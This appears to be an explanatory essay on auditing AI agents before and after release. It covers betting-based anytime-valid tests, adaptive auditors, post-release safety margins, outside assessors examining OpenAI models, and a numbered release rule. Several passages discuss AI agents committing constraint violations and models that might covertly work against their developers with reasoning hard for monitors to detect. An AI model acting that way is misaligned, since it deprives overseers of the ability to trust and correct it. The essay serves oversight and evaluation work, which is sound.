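A different kind of test stays valid however often people check the results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests to audit AI systems and explains them as a series of bets.

Suppose a sceptic claims that an agent breaks a constraint in at least one task in ten. A bettor who thinks the true rate is one in 20 starts with $1 and bets on every task, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly one in ten:

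- A clean task multiplies the bettor's money by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056.
- A violation multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5.

If the rate is exactly one in ten, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the bettor cannot expect to make money, no matter when they stop. If the rate is higher, the bettor loses on average. So if the sceptic is right, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. The company can therefore check the total after every task and reject the sceptic's claim as soon as the total reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting the claim if it is true.

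The bettor needs 56 clean tasks to reach $20, plus about 13 more for each violation. A bolder bettor could stake everything on each task being clean, which is equivalent to the zero-violation rule. Each clean task would then multiply the money by 1/0.9, so the bettor would reach $20 after only 29 clean tasks, but a single violation would lose all the money.

Statisticians call the bettor's running total an e-process. In this simple form it is a likelihood ratio, which compares the hoped-for rate with the limit. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that the test is equivalent to Abraham Wald's classic sequential test without the boundary for giving up. For the agent, a bet that the rate is one in 10 million, against the limit of 2.7 in 10 million, compares with the fixed trials as follows:

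| Violations so far | Actions needed in a fixed trial | Actions needed in the betting test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 million | 17 million |
| 1 | 17 million | 23 million |
| 2 | 23 million | 29 million |
| 3 | 28 million | 35 million |

Being able to stop at any time adds about six million actions to the trial, roughly as many as allowing one more violation would, but the company doesn't have to decide in advance how many violations to allow. A safe agent with a violation rate of one in 10 million will eventually pass, after about 41 million actions on average, whereas it fails the three-violation trial 31% of the time.

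### When the auditor chooses the next test

The agent's trial uses ordinary work, but an auditor looking for weaknesses chooses each test based on the last result. Zhou and colleagues show that such an audit can establish a failure early but not a pass. They test the claim that the system meets a target on every sufficiently large group of inputs against the claim that the auditor will find a group on which it doesn't, within a fixed number of tests. Until the auditor has run all of those tests, no valid statistical test with a 5% error rate can have more than a 5% chance of declaring a pass, even if the system deserves one. Declaring a pass earlier would require predicting what the auditor was about to find.

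One test of the method used a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, above the target of 83%, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The automated auditor wasn't given the categories, yet it learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In a separate experiment with science questions, an auditor given the fault's location could demonstrate the fault with 15 to 25 questions, while auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed the faulty system.

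A pass therefore means little if the auditor is weak. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the whole system only if the auditor would always find a fault given enough tests. Their experiments also looked for faults affecting at least 5% of inputs, which are far more common than the agent's violations.

### The margin that remains after release

A pass describes the agent at the time of the trial. Engineers have reason to keep measuring physical machines because parts wear out. Suppose a robot must stop within 2 metres and stops within 1.5 when it leaves the factory, a margin of half a metre. If worn brakes lengthen the distance to 1.8 metres, the robot still passes, but it has lost more than half its margin.

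*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring after release as a stage in a system's life, alongside design and testing. It also warns that an error in one component changes what the next one receives. In one of its examples, a driverless taxi misread a collision and dragged a pedestrian by pulling over instead of staying where it was. Separate margins for perception and planning may not show how the two behave together, so a company should also track a margin for the whole system.

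For the agent, the margin is the gap between the tolerable rate and the upper confidence bound on its recent rate. The limit allows about 82 violations in 30 days at 10 million actions a day. With invented counts:

| Month after release | Violations | Upper bound for the month | Share of the limit still unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 29 | 65% |
| 2 | 50 | 63 | 23% |

The agent is within its limit in both months, but its violations have more than doubled. The company could stop granting new permissions whenever the margin falls below 50%, and look for the cause before the agent reaches the limit.

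To decide when to return the agent to the earlier stage, the company needs a rule that stays valid under constant checking. It can get one by now betting that the agent exceeds the limit. A bettor who thinks the agent has twice the tolerable violation rate starts with $1, doubles the total after each violation, and multiplies it by 0.065 for each day that passes. The company withdraws the agent if the total reaches $20. If the agent is within the limit, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%.

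After a month in which the agent behaved well, this bettor would have almost no money left and would be slow to detect a new fault. Zhou and colleagues deal with a similar problem, in which an auditor needs time to find a fault, by splitting the stake among many starting points. If the company splits the $1 among 365 bettors who start on successive days, the pooled money reaches $20 an average of about two days after the agent's violation rate rises to one in a million. The agent would commit about 22 violations in that time. If the rate rose only to twice the limit, detection would take about nine days.

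The response to a severe violation can't wait for statistics. OpenAI already uses a numerical rule for urgent cases, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But the agent would take about 417,000 actions in that hour, more than in its original trial, so it needs an automatic stop for the worst violations.

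### Who measures

All these rules depend on someone counting honestly. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations whose staff would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code and training data. The table draws on terms reported by thezvi and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

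| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR's own proposal |
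| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce has disclosed its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. Its staff have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and their unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

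Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

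The restriction on internal models is the most damaging one for an advancement threshold. Models that have not yet been released are internal, so the public would get no results from Transluce on the models whose advancement is in question. Mowshowitz also observes in thezvi that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which somebody has to do if a threshold is to bind the company.

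Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay is sensible for a security hole, but a fix creates a new version, so the published report should give the original failed result alongside the new one.

An assessor for the agent's trial would need less access than a general investigator but firmer rights to hold the withheld tests, read the complete log, grade violations and publish the result of every attempt. The law may eventually grant some of these rights. According to MINT Research, Illinois will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries.

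### A safety case instead of a number

Some developers prefer to decide by safety case, an argument in which a trial result is one piece of evidence among several. OpenAI says that the outside assessments complement its own safety cases. Apollo's assessment examines four claims of the kind such an argument contains: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

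Reviewers can see how these claims depend on one another. If subversive reasoning would be hard to detect, for example, the absence of known attempts means little. They can also consider evidence that does not fit into a violation count, such as backups or a permission system. But they still need numbers. If reviewers are 95% confident in each of four claims, their confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

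The main objection is that people can bend a judgement more easily than a fixed number. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", but did not say how much more. By contrast, if the rule allows three violations and the agent commits four, the company can still release the agent, but everyone can see that the company broke the rule.

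People can skew a number by choosing what to count, and a numerical threshold doesn't cover dangers that nobody foresaw. It is therefore best to combine the threshold with a panel's review of the safety case. Failing the threshold should block release automatically, while passing should only allow the safety case to go forward. The panel can then be stricter than the threshold but never more lenient. This arrangement will wrongly block more systems, including some that the panel would rightly have let through.

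### The complete rule

For the agent in the running example, the written rule could be:

1. **Limit.** After release, the agent may commit at most 1,000 violations a year in 3.65 billion actions. The company tolerates one severe incident in ten years and estimates that one violation in 10,000 causes one.
2. **Version.** Before the trial, the company freezes the model, instructions, tools, permissions and oversight policy. Any change ends the attempt.
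3. **Exposure.** Copies of the agent complete 566,000 tasks, or about 28.3 million actions, sampled from the kind of customer work it will do after release. If the monitor can be shown to catch only a share r of planted violations, the company divides these figures by r. If affected tasks contain more than one violation on average, it multiplies them by that average.
4. **Counting.** An outside assessor grades every violation as severe or minor, using written definitions and without knowing the running total. The assessor excludes no task or day after seeing its result.
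5. **Pass mark.** The agent passes if it commits no severe violations and no more than three tasks contain minor ones. The company may stop early after a failure but not to declare a pass.
6. **Withheld test.** The agent also completes 1.1 million simulated deletion situations that the developer has not seen, without a forbidden deletion. The assessor replaces the test after each failed attempt.
7. **Attempts.** The company registers every attempt in advance, and the assessor publishes every result. A second attempt needs 640,000 tasks and a third 711,000.
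8. **Explanations.** Interpretability coverage has no pass mark. The assessor reports how many planted problems auditors found in copies of the agent, and how many false alarms they raised.
9. **Decision.** A failure blocks release. After a pass, a panel reviews the safety case and may still refuse.
10. **Return.** The company increases the agent's use in steps. It returns the agent to the restricted stage after any severe violation, when the pooled bets reach $20, or if the monitor stops working. The agent then needs a new attempt.
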